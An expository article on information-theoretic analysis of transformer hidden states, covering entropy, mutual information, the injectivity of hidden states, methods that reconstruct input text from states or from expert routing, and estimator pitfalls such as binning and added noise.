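# Information-theoretic measures of what language models' hidden states encode about past and future text

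## Hidden states, entropy and mutual information

An autoregressive language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given everything before it. Nearly all current models do this with a transformer, a neural network that turns the text into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, and computes its prediction from them. The prediction depends on the text only through these numbers, so they must contain whatever information from the text the model uses. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 as a mathematics of communication, measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It can be used to measure how much information a hidden state contains about the text so far and about the text still to come.

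Researchers have tried to measure what hidden states encode about past and future text since at least 2019, when Voita, Sennrich and Titov found in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* that information about the past decreases toward the upper layers of a language model as predictions about the future form. The definitions behind such a result are short but hard to apply, because the exact values for a trained transformer are often either trivial or impossible to estimate. Every practical measure therefore uses a coarser substitute.

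### Inside a decoder-only transformer

The network receives text as a sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, where the subscript is the position. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary V. For each position, the network looks up the token's embedding, which is a vector, and passes it through L layers. The hidden state hₜˡ is the vector at position t after layer l, and hₜ⁰ is the embedding. A small research model might have 12 layers and 768 numbers in each vector.

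Every layer adds two corrections to the vector it receives. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the step at one position as

hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + Δ(attention) + Δ(feed-forward).

The feed-forward correction depends only on its own position, whereas attention adds a weighted average of vectors computed from the states at several positions. The weights depend on how well those states match the current one. In a decoder-only transformer, a mask restricts the average to positions up to and including t, so the state hₜˡ depends only on x₁, …, xₜ. After the last layer, the readout converts hₜᴸ into probabilities for xₜ₊₁. It normalises hₜᴸ and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, which gives a score for each token. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by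 the sum of the results to give the probabilities.

The model predicts token t+1 from the state at position t alone, but attention at later positions also reads that state. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, therefore describes each state as used both to store context for later tokens and to predict the next one. So a state may hold a lot of information about the past that is irrelevant to the next token.

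Attention passes information only from earlier positions to later ones, and from each layer to the next one up. When a model generates text, a state in a deep layer can therefore influence shallower layers only through the token it produces, which becomes the next input. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, put the capacity of this path at log₂|V| bits per token, or about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000.

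### Texts as random variables

Entropy and mutual information apply to random variables, quantities whose values vary from draw to draw with definite probabilities. Here each draw is a document picked at random from a corpus. For a fixed position t, the draw determines the values of several random variables: the context Cₜ (all tokens up to and including position t), the next token Xₜ₊₁, the later tokens Xₜ₊₂, Xₜ₊₃ and so on, and the state hₜˡ at each layer. With the weights fixed, the state varies only because the context varies.

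Mutual information is therefore defined for a distribution of texts, not for a single prompt. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* describes it as a functional of the joint distribution. With a single prompt, the context has only one possible value, so its entropy is zero and there is no uncertainty for a state to reduce. For the same model, mutual information also depends on the corpus. If the model's states separate French contexts from English ones, they carry one bit about the language on an even mixture of the two and none on an all-English corpus.

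*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) draws its texts from the language model's own distribution over strings instead of a corpus. It defines the joint probability of a word and a hidden state as the frequency with which the two occur together, averaged over the positions of a string. The resulting information values describe text as the model generates it, though the framework also allows natural text from another source. The paper also notes that although hidden states are vectors of real numbers, the possible states are countable, because there is one for each finite string. The information measures can therefore be written as sums instead of integrals, but the sums have far too many terms to compute.

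### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

The definitions below follow Cover and Thomas (2006), in *Elements of Information Theory*, the standard textbook. The entropy of a discrete random variable X with probabilities p(x) is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The smallest average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify X lies between H(X) and H(X) + 1. Entropy is never negative, and it is at most the logarithm of the number of possible values, a maximum it reaches when all values are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

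A toy corpus illustrates the other quantities. Each text has two tokens: a number word (the context C) and a next token Y.

| Context C | Y = "cat" | Y = "cats" | Y = "more" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "one" | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| "two" | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| "three" | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Total | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

The context has entropy ½·1 + ¼·2 + ¼·2 = 1.5 bits. The totals for Y are the same three numbers in another order, so H(Y) is 1.5 bits too.

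**Conditional entropy**, H(Y|C), is the uncertainty about Y that remains in each context, averaged over contexts. After any of the three number words, a noun and "more" are equally likely, so H(Y|C) = 1 bit.

**Mutual information** is the reduction:

I(C;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|C) = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 bit.

Mutual information is symmetric. Seeing "cat" identifies the context, "cats" leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about it, and "more" leaves the full 1.5 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 1 bit, so H(C) − H(C|Y) is again 0.5 bits.

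**KL divergence** compares two distributions over the same variable:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p‖q) is the expected number of extra bits needed to encode data from p with a code built for q. Suppose the true distribution p gives "cat" and "more" probability ½ each after "one", while a model's distribution q gives them ¼ and ¾. Then D(p‖q) = ½ log₂ 2 + ½ log₂ ⅔ = 0.2075 bit. Exchanging p and q gives 0.1887 bit, so the divergence is not symmetric and therefore not a distance. It is never negative, is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and is infinite if q gives zero probability to an outcome that has positive probability under p.

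**Cross-entropy** is the average length of the mismatched code, H(p) + D(p‖q), or 1.2075 bits in the example. The training loss of a language model is a cross-entropy, computed as the average of −log q over the tokens that come next. The entropy of the text does not depend on the model, so training can lower the loss only by lowering the divergence. We cannot tell from the loss alone how much divergence is left. A 12-layer transformer that Kim trained on 20 billion tokens of web text reached 2.865 nats per token, or 4.13 bits, compared with 15.6 bits for uniform guessing over its vocabulary of about 50,000. The true conditional entropy of that text is at most 4.13 bits per token, but nobody knows how much lower it is.

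Mutual information is itself a divergence, between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent:

I(C;Y) = D( p(c,y) ‖ p(c)p(y) ).

In the toy corpus, a model that ignored the context and always predicted the bottom row of the table would use 0.5 bit more than necessary after every number word, which equals I(C;Y). The formula also shows that mutual information is never negative and is zero exactly when the variables are independent.

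**Conditional mutual information**, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), is the information Y adds about X when Z is already known. In the toy corpus, a hidden state N that records only whether the number word is singular or plural would carry 1 of the context's 1.5 bits. It would carry 0.5 bit about the next token, which is all the information the context contains about that token, so I(C;Y|N) = 0 and the exact number word doesn't help prediction once N is known. For real text, Kim's losses give a rough estimate of how much information the earlier tokens add to the current one about the next token. A predictor that uses only the current token has a loss of 5.24 nats, against 2.865 for the transformer, a difference of about 2.4 nats or 3.4 bits. The estimate is rough because each loss exceeds the corresponding conditional entropy by an unknown amount.

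Conditioning can also raise mutual information. For example, two independent fair bits have zero mutual information, but given their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 otherwise, each bit determines the other and their mutual information is 1 bit. Either bit alone also gives no information about the exclusive-or, although the two together determine it. Similarly, two earlier words can determine the next word together even if neither is informative alone, so adding up the information from single tokens does not measure how informative the whole context is about the next word.

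### Four theorems

The chain rule gives the correct way to add. For entropy and for mutual information it reads

H(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Σ H(Xᵢ | X₁, …, Xᵢ₋₁)

I(X₁, …, Xₙ ; Y) = Σ I(Xᵢ ; Y | X₁, …, Xᵢ₋₁).

Both chain rules hold because a joint probability is a product of conditional probabilities and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The entropy version is why a language model's per-token losses add up to the code length of a whole text. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) applies the mutual information version to a model's representation Z, and separates the information about the current token, I(Z;xₜ), from the information about the preceding token given the current one, I(Z;xₜ₋₁|xₜ). The conditioning is needed because a state that records only the token "York" still has information about a preceding "New".

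Mutual information is also invariant under invertible maps. If f is one-to-one, then I(f(X);Y) = I(X;Y), because f only renames the values of X and leaves their joint probabilities with Y unchanged. Rotating a hidden state, rescaling it or shuffling its coordinates therefore does not change its information about anything. This invariance makes mutual information independent of arbitrary choices of basis, but it is also a serious limitation, because information can be preserved in a form the model cannot use. For example, encrypting every state with a fixed key is invertible, so it would preserve the mutual information with the next token, but the readout could not use the encrypted states.

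The data processing inequality concerns variables in a Markov chain X → Y → Z, which means that Z depends on X only through Y. It states that I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). The proof expands I(X;Y,Z) with the chain rule in both orders:

I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y).

The last term is zero because of the Markov property, and I(X;Y|Z) cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. Anything computed from Y alone can serve as Z. Equality holds when the computation discards only information that is irrelevant to X. The singular-or-plural state is an example, with the next token as X.

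Fano's inequality links these averages to the error rate of an actual guess. If Pₑ is the probability of guessing X wrongly from Y, then

Pₑ ≥ (H(X|Y) − 1) / log₂|X|,

where |X| is the number of possible values. To recover X after the guess, it is enough to learn whether the guess was right, which costs at most 1 bit, and in the cases where it was wrong to learn the correct value, which costs at most log₂|X| bits. The remaining uncertainty cannot exceed that total. Suppose a state leaves 5 bits of uncertainty about the previous token, in a vocabulary of 100,000. Then every method of reading that token off the state, however elaborate, errs at least 24 percent of the time. The bound requires the true conditional entropy. A trained classifier with a loss of 5 bits supports no such conclusion, because its loss is only an upper limit on that entropy, and a better classifier might do well.

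### Whole layers and single positions

Let Sˡ stand for all the states of one layer up to position t, that is h₁ˡ, …, hₜˡ taken together. Layer l+1 computes Sˡ⁺¹ from Sˡ and from nothing else, so the layers form a Markov chain:

Cₜ → S⁰ → S¹ → … → Sᴸ.

By the data processing inequality, the mutual information I(Cₜ;Sˡ) between the context and the states at layer l cannot increase with l. The same is true of the information the states carry about any variable connected to them only through the context, such as the next token Xₜ₊₁. Counting all positions, the embeddings at the bottom of the network therefore carry at least as much information about Xₜ₊₁ as any later layer does. The later layers move that information to the position where the readout needs it and put it in a form the readout can use.

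The information in the state at a single position can increase from one layer to the next. The state hₜˡ⁺¹ is a function of all of Sˡ, not of hₜˡ alone, so the states at one position do not form a Markov chain across layers. At layer 0 the state is the embedding of the current token, so I(hₜ⁰;Xₜ₋₁|Xₜ) = 0. Attention in layer 1 can add a vector computed from the previous token's embedding, which makes the conditional information positive. For any Y that depends on the states only through the context, the information at one position is still bounded by I(hₜˡ;Y) ≤ I(Sˡ⁻¹;Y) ≤ I(Cₜ;Y).

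*InfoFlow* (2026) models this process by replacing each hidden vector with the set of input positions whose content is still accessible from it. Each position's set initially contains only itself. If each attention head selects one position, the new state draws on those positions and its own, so with k heads a set can grow at most (k+1)-fold per layer. A head that aggregates the entire sequence adds every position to the set in one step. The sets record where content could have come from but don't measure it in bits.

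Mutual information measured at a single position can rise from one layer to the next. Voita and colleagues trained the same transformer architecture on several objectives, including masked language modelling, in which the network predicts tokens that have been randomly masked or replaced. They collected the states of 5 million occurrences of frequent tokens, grouped them into 10,000 clusters at each layer, and computed the mutual information between the cluster and the token at that position. In the masked model, this mutual information fell through the lower layers and recovered in the top two. They point out that it could not fall and then rise if it were measured over entire layers, but a single position can regain information from the other tokens in the sentence. In the left-to-right language model, information about the current token declined with depth while information about the next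 one grew.

The decline is in the information that survives clustering, because states with the same current token no longer fall into the same few clusters in the upper layers. The exact state still retains the token, since different contexts almost surely give different states, as Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025). The estimated curve can also rise or fall where the exact one is flat, because clustering is an extra processing step at each layer and the clusters of one layer do not determine those of the next.

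*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how context accumulates in hidden states by estimating their entropy. Because a state is a function of its context, H(hₜˡ|Cₜ) = 0, and the entropy of the state equals its mutual information with the context. The study ran 262,144 sentences through Llama 3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, and estimated the entropy at positions 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024. At a given position, the estimate was higher in deeper layers, which is consistent with attention adding context layer by layer. Within a layer, it rose with prefix length and then levelled off, at longer prefixes in deeper layers. The paper interprets the plateau as a fixed bandwidth, beyond which a layer discards or distorts information. Given the injectivity result, the plateau more plausibly reflects a limit of the estimator than a limit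 on what the exact states contain.

Kim provides evidence that the loss of information about the past at a single position is related to the hidden state's two roles, storing context and predicting the next token. Kim trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on frozen hidden states. A lower probe loss means that the target is easier to read from the state. In an ordinary 12-layer transformer, the loss for the previous token rose from 2.16 nats at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12. Kim then trained models with separate stacks of layers for storage and prediction. In one such model, with 12 layers in each stack, the previous token was still readable at the last layer of the storage stack, where the loss was 2.03 nats. In the prediction stack, the loss for the previous token rose from 3.44 nats at layer 4 to 4.45 at layer 12, while the loss for the next token fell.

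## What a hidden state exactly determines about its context

Different contexts almost surely give different hidden states, so the exact state at the last layer determines every token of the context, including the previous token, which Kim's probes struggled to read there. The exact mutual information between context and state is therefore the same at every layer from the first to the last, and it cannot show how layers differ in the information they keep.

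The information a state carries about its context is the state's own entropy, because the context determines the state. If different contexts always give different states, each state occurs exactly as often as its context, and the two have the same entropy:

I(Cₜ;hₜˡ) = H(Cₜ) for l = 1, …, L.

The embeddings at layer 0 are the exception, since each carries only H(Xₜ), the entropy of one token. The first attention layer raises this to the entropy of the whole context, and later layers leave it there. Exact information about the next token also reaches its full value at layer 1. Because the state determines the context, I(hₜˡ;Xₜ₊₁) = I(Cₜ;Xₜ₊₁) at every layer from 1 to L, although the readout could make little use of the state at layer 1.

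### Why different contexts give different states

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, in a decoder-only transformer with a finite vocabulary and a maximum context length, the map from prompts to last-token states is injective with probability one, meaning that no two different prompts produce the same state. The proof requires that the initial weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and that training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. The network's components must also be real-analytic, which means that near every point they equal a convergent power series. Polynomials, exponentials and the usual normalisation qualify, as does any function built from them by adding, multiplying, composing, or dividing by a function that is never zero.

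The proof takes two different prompts s and s′ and treats the weights θ as the variable. Let

g(θ) = ‖h(s;θ) − h(s′;θ)‖²,

which is zero exactly when the two prompts collide, that is, when they give the same state. Because the network is real-analytic in its weights, so is g. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane. A single choice of weights with g(θ) > 0 is enough to rule out the first possibility. If the prompts differ in their last token or in length, switching off the attention and feed-forward corrections leaves only the token and position embeddings, which differ. If they differ earlier, one attention head can attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ and copy that token's vector to the end.

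Each prompt pair's collision set has zero volume, and there are finitely many pairs, so the union of these sets also has zero volume. Weights drawn from a probability density therefore fall in that union with probability zero.

Training could break this only by mapping a region of positive volume into the collision set. A gradient step moves θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. The Jacobian determinant of this map gives the factor by which the step changes small volumes. It is real-analytic and not identically zero, so it vanishes only on a set of measure zero. Everywhere else the step is locally invertible, so the weights still have a density afterwards. The argument works for any choice of training batches. Training may bring two states extremely close together, but it makes them equal with probability zero.

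Nikolaou and colleagues state the theorem for the final layer. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) proves a version for each layer separately. At a given layer, either some pair of prompts collides whatever the weights, or collisions occur only for a set of weights of measure zero. The attention head that separates two prompts needs only one layer, so a transformer with position embeddings falls in the second case from layer 1 upwards. The first case occurs in a model that encodes only the distances between tokens and adds no start marker. In such a model, repeating a token two or three times always gives the same last state, because attention averages identical vectors. Those prompts differ in length, so the example does not affect the formula above, which compares contexts of one fixed length.

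### Where the theorem stops

Some collisions are easy to construct. If two vocabulary items have the same embedding vector, swapping one for the other leaves every hidden state unchanged. Nikolaou and colleagues call this tying, a term also used for the common practice of sharing one matrix between the embeddings and the readout, which leaves the tokens' vectors distinct. Two identical position embeddings can also produce collisions if the other weights suppress every other signal of position. Random initialisation produces neither case.

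Non-analytic components are a more realistic exception. The ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a kink at zero, so the proof does not cover it. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 language models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, and found that all of them use real-analytic activations. Von Strauss also excludes hard clipping of weights or gradients and low-precision updates, some of which are common in training.

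Finite precision is the deepest exception. A computer stores weights and states on a finite grid, where arguments about volume no longer rule out collisions, and some collisions must exist because there are more sequences than states. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 and reads up to 1,024 tokens, which allows about 2¹⁵⁹⁹² full-length sequences. Its state has 768 coordinates, so at 16 bits each it can take at most 2¹²²⁸⁸ values, and many sequences must share one. Nearly all of these sequences are random strings that nobody would write, so experiments are needed to find out whether contexts that do occur ever collide.

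### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large text collections and Python code. They compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion in all, and counted a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision. They found no collisions at any layer of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4-mini or TinyStories-33M. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through the layers and 0.620 after the last. Von Strauss found that the vectors get longer with depth and that the separation stays roughly constant when divided by their average length, so the growth in distance does not mean that later layers hold more information.

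A random sample might miss the hardest cases, so Nikolaou and colleagues also took the 10 prompts with the closest states and appended every vocabulary token to each. For Gemma 3-1B this gave more than 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. Another test used 10,000 Wikipedia passages of 50 tokens, all followed by the same unfinished sentence about the quick brown fox and the lazy dog. The next word was "dog" whatever the passage, yet the final states of different passages were at least 3.49 apart in Mistral-7B and 6.23 in Llama-3.1-8B.

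The effect of rounding depends on whether one rounds the weights or the states. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 or 8 bits and found no collisions, since a network with rounded weights still computes finely graded states. Von Strauss rounded the states and found no collisions at 8 bits per coordinate, but at 4 bits Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. No states can merge if each moves by less than half the smallest distance between any two of them. Rounding moves each coordinate by at most half a step, so a vector of d coordinates moves by at most √d/2 steps. Von Strauss set the step from the largest coordinate in each layer, which makes the steps coarse in layers where a few coordinates are very large.

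### Recovering the text

If the states determine the text, it should be possible to compute the text from them. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm for this, SipIt, which recovers the tokens from left to right. It needs the model's weights and the states at every position of one layer.

1. Propose a token for position t, and run the model on the tokens recovered so far followed by the proposed one.
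2. Compare the resulting state at position t with the observed state.
3. If they agree within a small tolerance, keep the token and move to position t+1. Otherwise, propose another token.

SipIt can recover a text one token at a time because the causal mask makes each hidden state depend only on the current and earlier tokens. Once the earlier tokens are known, almost surely only one vocabulary entry produces the observed hidden state. Recovering T tokens therefore takes at most T·|V| trials, where |V| is the vocabulary size, while a search over whole texts would have |V|ᵀ candidates. SipIt uses the gradient of the mismatch between the candidate and observed hidden states to decide which tokens to try first.

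On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 small, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order also succeeded but took 3,890 seconds. On versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, SipIt recovered 50 ten-token prompts perfectly and tried less than 0.22 percent of the vocabulary per token.

Other search methods do less well on the same states. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) replaced the unknown token's embedding at each position with a freely adjustable vector. They optimised the vector until the model's state matched the observed one, then looked for a real token nearby. On ten-token prompts from web text, their standard setting recovered 66.9 percent of prompts without error from the last layer of GPT-2 small. Doubling the optimisation steps and raising the number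 of candidate tokens from 2,000 to 10,000 increased this to 97.5 percent. The failures were mostly frequent function words, whose embeddings lie close to many others. SipIt recovered all of the 100 prompts on which they compared the methods, so the states contained everything needed and the errors came from the search. SipIt took 0.65 seconds per token, compared with 17.8 for their standard setting.

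Both methods use the states at all positions, so each state has to supply only one new token, or at most about 16 bits for GPT-2. Their success shows that the states of a layer together determine the text. The theorem implies that the last state alone also does, but the methods' success is weaker evidence for this. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for recovering the text from the last state alone to future work.

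Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, trained a decoder to reconstruct text from a single last-token state. A small adapter network feeds the state into a second language model, which writes out the text. After training on 640,000 Wikipedia passages of 16 tokens, the system recovered roughly half of the tokens in new passages. It recovered a smaller share of the tokens in longer passages, though it preserved the general meaning better than the exact wording. By the theorem, the state still determines the missing tokens, so the result measures how much this limited decoder can extract.

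Much coarser signals than the full state also reveal most of a text. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token based on the token's hidden state. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, recorded only which experts were selected in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that uses 4 of 32 experts per token in each of its 24 layers. They trained a decoder on the selections for 100 million tokens of web text. On new sequences of 32 tokens, it identified 91.2 percent of the tokens exactly. A simpler decoder, given the selections for one token at a time, identified 63.1 percent.

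There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 experts from 32, so one layer's selection can carry at most 15.1 bits, and 24 layers at most 363 bits per token. Nuriyev and Kulp estimated the entropy of each layer's selections from their frequencies, and these estimates total 206 bits. That total is still an upper limit, because the layers' selections carry overlapping information. With the decoder's error rate of 8.8 percent and a vocabulary of 201,088, Fano's inequality limits the remaining uncertainty about a token to 1 + 0.088 × 17.6, or about 2.6 bits on average. The better decoder read the selections for the whole sequence at once, so it could exploit the regularities of English, and Nuriyev and Kulp did not test systematically how accuracy changes with sequence length.

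### Binning measures how closely states cluster

Constant mutual information was already a problem in earlier research on classifiers. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported that the layers of a small classifier lose information about the input during most of training while keeping information about the label. They called this compression and suggested that it explains why deep networks work on new data. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that the exact information could not have fallen, because the classifier was deterministic and its activation function was strictly increasing. In such a network, the mutual information between a continuous input and a layer is infinite, since the layer preserves arbitrarily small differences between inputs. If the inputs are instead N equally likely examples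 from a dataset, the mutual information is log N for almost all weights. Neither value can change during training. A language model belongs to the second case, with H(Cₜ) replacing log N because contexts are not equally likely.

The curves that fell were estimated by binning, which divides each neuron's range into intervals and records only which interval contains each value. The binned state's mutual information with the input is again its own entropy, which is high when the states are spread over many combinations of intervals and low when they are concentrated in a few.

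Suppose four equally likely contexts give one-number states of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The states are distinct, so they carry exactly 2 bits about the context. With bins that start at zero, the estimates of this information are as follows:

| Bin width | States that share a bin | Estimated information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | none | 2 bits |
| 0.25 | 0.1 with 0.2, and 0.8 with 0.9 | 1 bit |
| 0.5 | 0.1 with 0.2, and 0.8 with 0.9 | 1 bit |
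| 1 | all four | 0 bits |

The middle rows count clusters, and two equally full clusters give 1 bit. Suppose "cat" follows the first two contexts and "dog" the other two. A later layer could still separate 0.1 from 0.2, because they are different numbers. With bins of 0.25, however, this layer appears to hold 1 bit about the context and 1 bit about the next token, as if it had discarded everything irrelevant to the prediction.

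If the bin width stays at 0.5 and the next layer halves every state, to 0.05, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.45, all four fall into one bin and the estimate drops from 1 bit to 0. If a further layer doubles them again, the estimate returns to 1 bit. The exact value stays at 2 bits throughout, and by the data processing inequality it could never rise along such a chain. In the review *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, Geiger (2020) notes that shrinking the states is equivalent to widening the bins, and that estimates need not obey the data processing inequality. Geiger concludes that the compression in published curves often fits a geometric explanation, in which the states shrink or cluster.

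Wide layers cause the opposite failure. Goldfeld and colleagues binned the layers of a network that classifies handwritten digits, with only two bins per neuron. The entropy stayed close to log 10,000, the maximum for the 10,000 images they used, at every layer and throughout training. A layer of 128 neurons has 2¹²⁸ cells, so almost every image had its own cell. A language model's state with 768 coordinates would have 2⁷⁶⁸ cells, so binning each coordinate tends to return the same constant as the exact calculation. Studies of language models instead group whole vectors, as Voita and colleagues did with their 10,000 clusters, or assign them softly to bins, as in work on compression during pretraining.

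### Adding noise to the network

Goldfeld and colleagues' remedy was to make the network itself noisy. They added independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation β to every hidden neuron, during training as well as measurement, so that the state of layer l became

Tₗ = fₗ(Tₗ₋₁) + Zₗ,

where fₗ is the layer's usual computation and Zₗ the noise. If two inputs lead to points much closer together than β, their noisy states overlap and nobody can reliably tell them apart. The mutual information is now finite, depends on the weights and obeys the data processing inequality. For the four states in the example, noise with β = 0.01 leaves almost exactly 2 bits, β = 0.1 about 1.2 bits and β = 1 less than 0.1 bit.

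Small amounts of noise barely affected performance. The digit classifier averaged 50 errors both without noise and at β = 0.05, 86 at β = 0.2, and about 2,200 at β = 0.5.

The information equals the entropy of the state over all inputs minus its average entropy for a fixed input. Goldfeld and colleagues estimated the entropy over all inputs by running n inputs through the network, centring a Gaussian of width β on each resulting point and computing the entropy of this mixture by random sampling. They estimated the entropy for a fixed input in the same way, but ran the same input many times with fresh noise. They proved an upper bound on the error that shrinks as 1/√n but grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the layer.

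The classifier from the 2017 study has hidden layers of at most 10 neurons. Even so, the theorem requires 4 billion samples to guarantee an error of about 0.8 nats, which is a tenth of the vertical scale of the plots. Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million, after checking that more samples did not change the result. The accuracy of the published curves therefore rests on that check and is not guaranteed by the theorem. For a transformer state with hundreds or thousands of coordinates, the theorem requires far too many samples to be practical.

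In the noisy version of that classifier, information about the input fell during training as states of the same class drew together. When Goldfeld and colleagues added a constraint that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal, tight clusters did not form and the information did not fall. Test accuracy was 98 percent with the constraint and 97 percent without it, which counts against the idea that compression is needed to perform well on new data. The entropy of the binned states followed the same trends as the information in the noisy network, although the values differed. Binning can therefore be used to measure clustering, even though it does not estimate the exact mutual information.

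Researchers must still choose the noise level, and Geiger observes that it plays much the same role as the bin width. The meaning of the measurement also depends on whether the network itself computes with the noise. In Goldfeld and colleagues' networks, every later layer receives the noisy values, so the network itself loses the information that is measured as lost. An analyst who adds noise only to recorded states learns how well someone could distinguish the noisy copies, but the network still computes with the original values.

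Rounding allows the same distinction. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, trained networks whose activations were rounded to a few bits in every forward pass, so later layers received only the rounded values. The states can then take only a finite number of values, so the mutual information over a finite dataset can be computed exactly without further binning. On the 4,096 inputs of the 2017 task, tanh networks compressed the input in their last hidden layer, while ReLU networks did not compress it in any hidden layer. When they binned ordinary networks after training, whether compression appeared could depend on the number of bins. Larger networks with many neurons per layer lost no information even at low precision.

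## How much of the context is needed to predict what follows

A hidden state determines its whole context, but much of the context makes no difference to what comes next. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, calls a state predictively sufficient if it gives the same next-token probabilities as the full context:

P(Xₜ₊₁ | hₜ) = P(Xₜ₊₁ | Cₜ).

The equality must hold for every token and every context that can occur. It fails if two contexts share a state but have different next-token probabilities, because any prediction computed from that state is the same for both.

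Chedid's example amounts to picking one of two biased coins at random and tossing it repeatedly. One coin lands on A 80 percent of the time, the other 20 percent. After AAB, the first coin is four times as likely as the second, so the probability of another A is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The sequences ABA and BAA give the same result, because the prediction depends only on the number of As minus the number of Bs, which is therefore a sufficient state.

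In this example, a sequence of three tosses has an entropy of 2.76 bits, and the difference has an entropy of 2.00 bits. Each provides only 0.18 bit of information about the fourth toss. No smaller summary would predict the fourth toss as well, because the four possible differences lead to four different predictions. A sufficient state may therefore have to store far more information about the past than it provides about the next token.

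A state can also be sufficient for predicting what follows and hold more information than the prediction needs. *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* (2026) compares two representations of an artificial process, one with eight possible values and one with four. Both predict the next observation equally well, but the first holds more information about the history (1.74 versus 1.34). A transformer's exact states are an extreme case of this excess because they keep the whole context. The paper tests sufficiency by checking whether adding the previous state improves a prediction made from the current one.

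Chedid mainly asks whether attention produces sufficient states. Attention averages vectors, which can obscure the original vectors. The average loses nothing relevant to prediction if each vector is the next-token distribution under one hypothesis and each weight is that hypothesis's probability. For example, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) give (0.65, 0.15, 0.20), which is the correct prediction. Chedid does not show that trained transformers meet these conditions.

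### Splitting the next-token loss

Let p(x|c) be the true probability of the next token given the context, p(x|h) the true probability given only the state, and q(x|h) the readout's prediction. The loss on one token splits as

−log q(x|h) = −log p(x|c) + log [p(x|c)/p(x|h)] + log [p(x|h)/q(x|h)].

Averaging over contexts and next tokens gives

loss = H(Xₜ₊₁|Cₜ) + I(Xₜ₊₁;Cₜ|hₜ) + E[D(p(·|hₜ)‖q(·|hₜ))].

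The first term is the entropy of the next token given the full context, which no model can reduce. The second is the information about the next token that is in the context but not in the hidden state, which Chedid calls representation information loss. It equals H(Xₜ₊₁|hₜ) − H(Xₜ₊₁|Cₜ), because the context determines the state. The third term is the readout's error relative to the best possible prediction from the state.

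Suppose two equally likely contexts have next-token probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Each distribution has an entropy of 0.469 bit. If both contexts give the same state, the best prediction from it is (0.5, 0.5). Chedid also considers a readout that outputs (0.6, 0.4) instead. In bits, the losses are as follows:

| States and prediction | Entropy given context | Lost by the state | Readout's error | Total loss |
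|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same state, (0.6, 0.4) | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.029 | 1.029 |
| Same state, (0.5, 0.5) | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0 | 1 |
| Different states, (0.5, 0.5) for both | 0.469 | 0 | 0.531 | 1 |
| Different states, correct predictions | 0.469 | 0 | 0 | 0.469 |

A better readout can remove the 0.029 bit in the first row but not the 0.531. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) derives the same kind of penalty for predictors with limited memory, and points out that further training cannot remove it while the representation stays fixed. The penalty also depends on how common each context is. If the first context were three times as common as the second, the best prediction from the shared state would be (0.7, 0.3). A state can be sufficient for the training texts and still fail on contexts absent from them.

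### What lossless states leave of representation loss

Different contexts almost surely give different states, so the second term is zero at every layer. In exact terms, all avoidable loss comes from the readout, as in the third row of the table.

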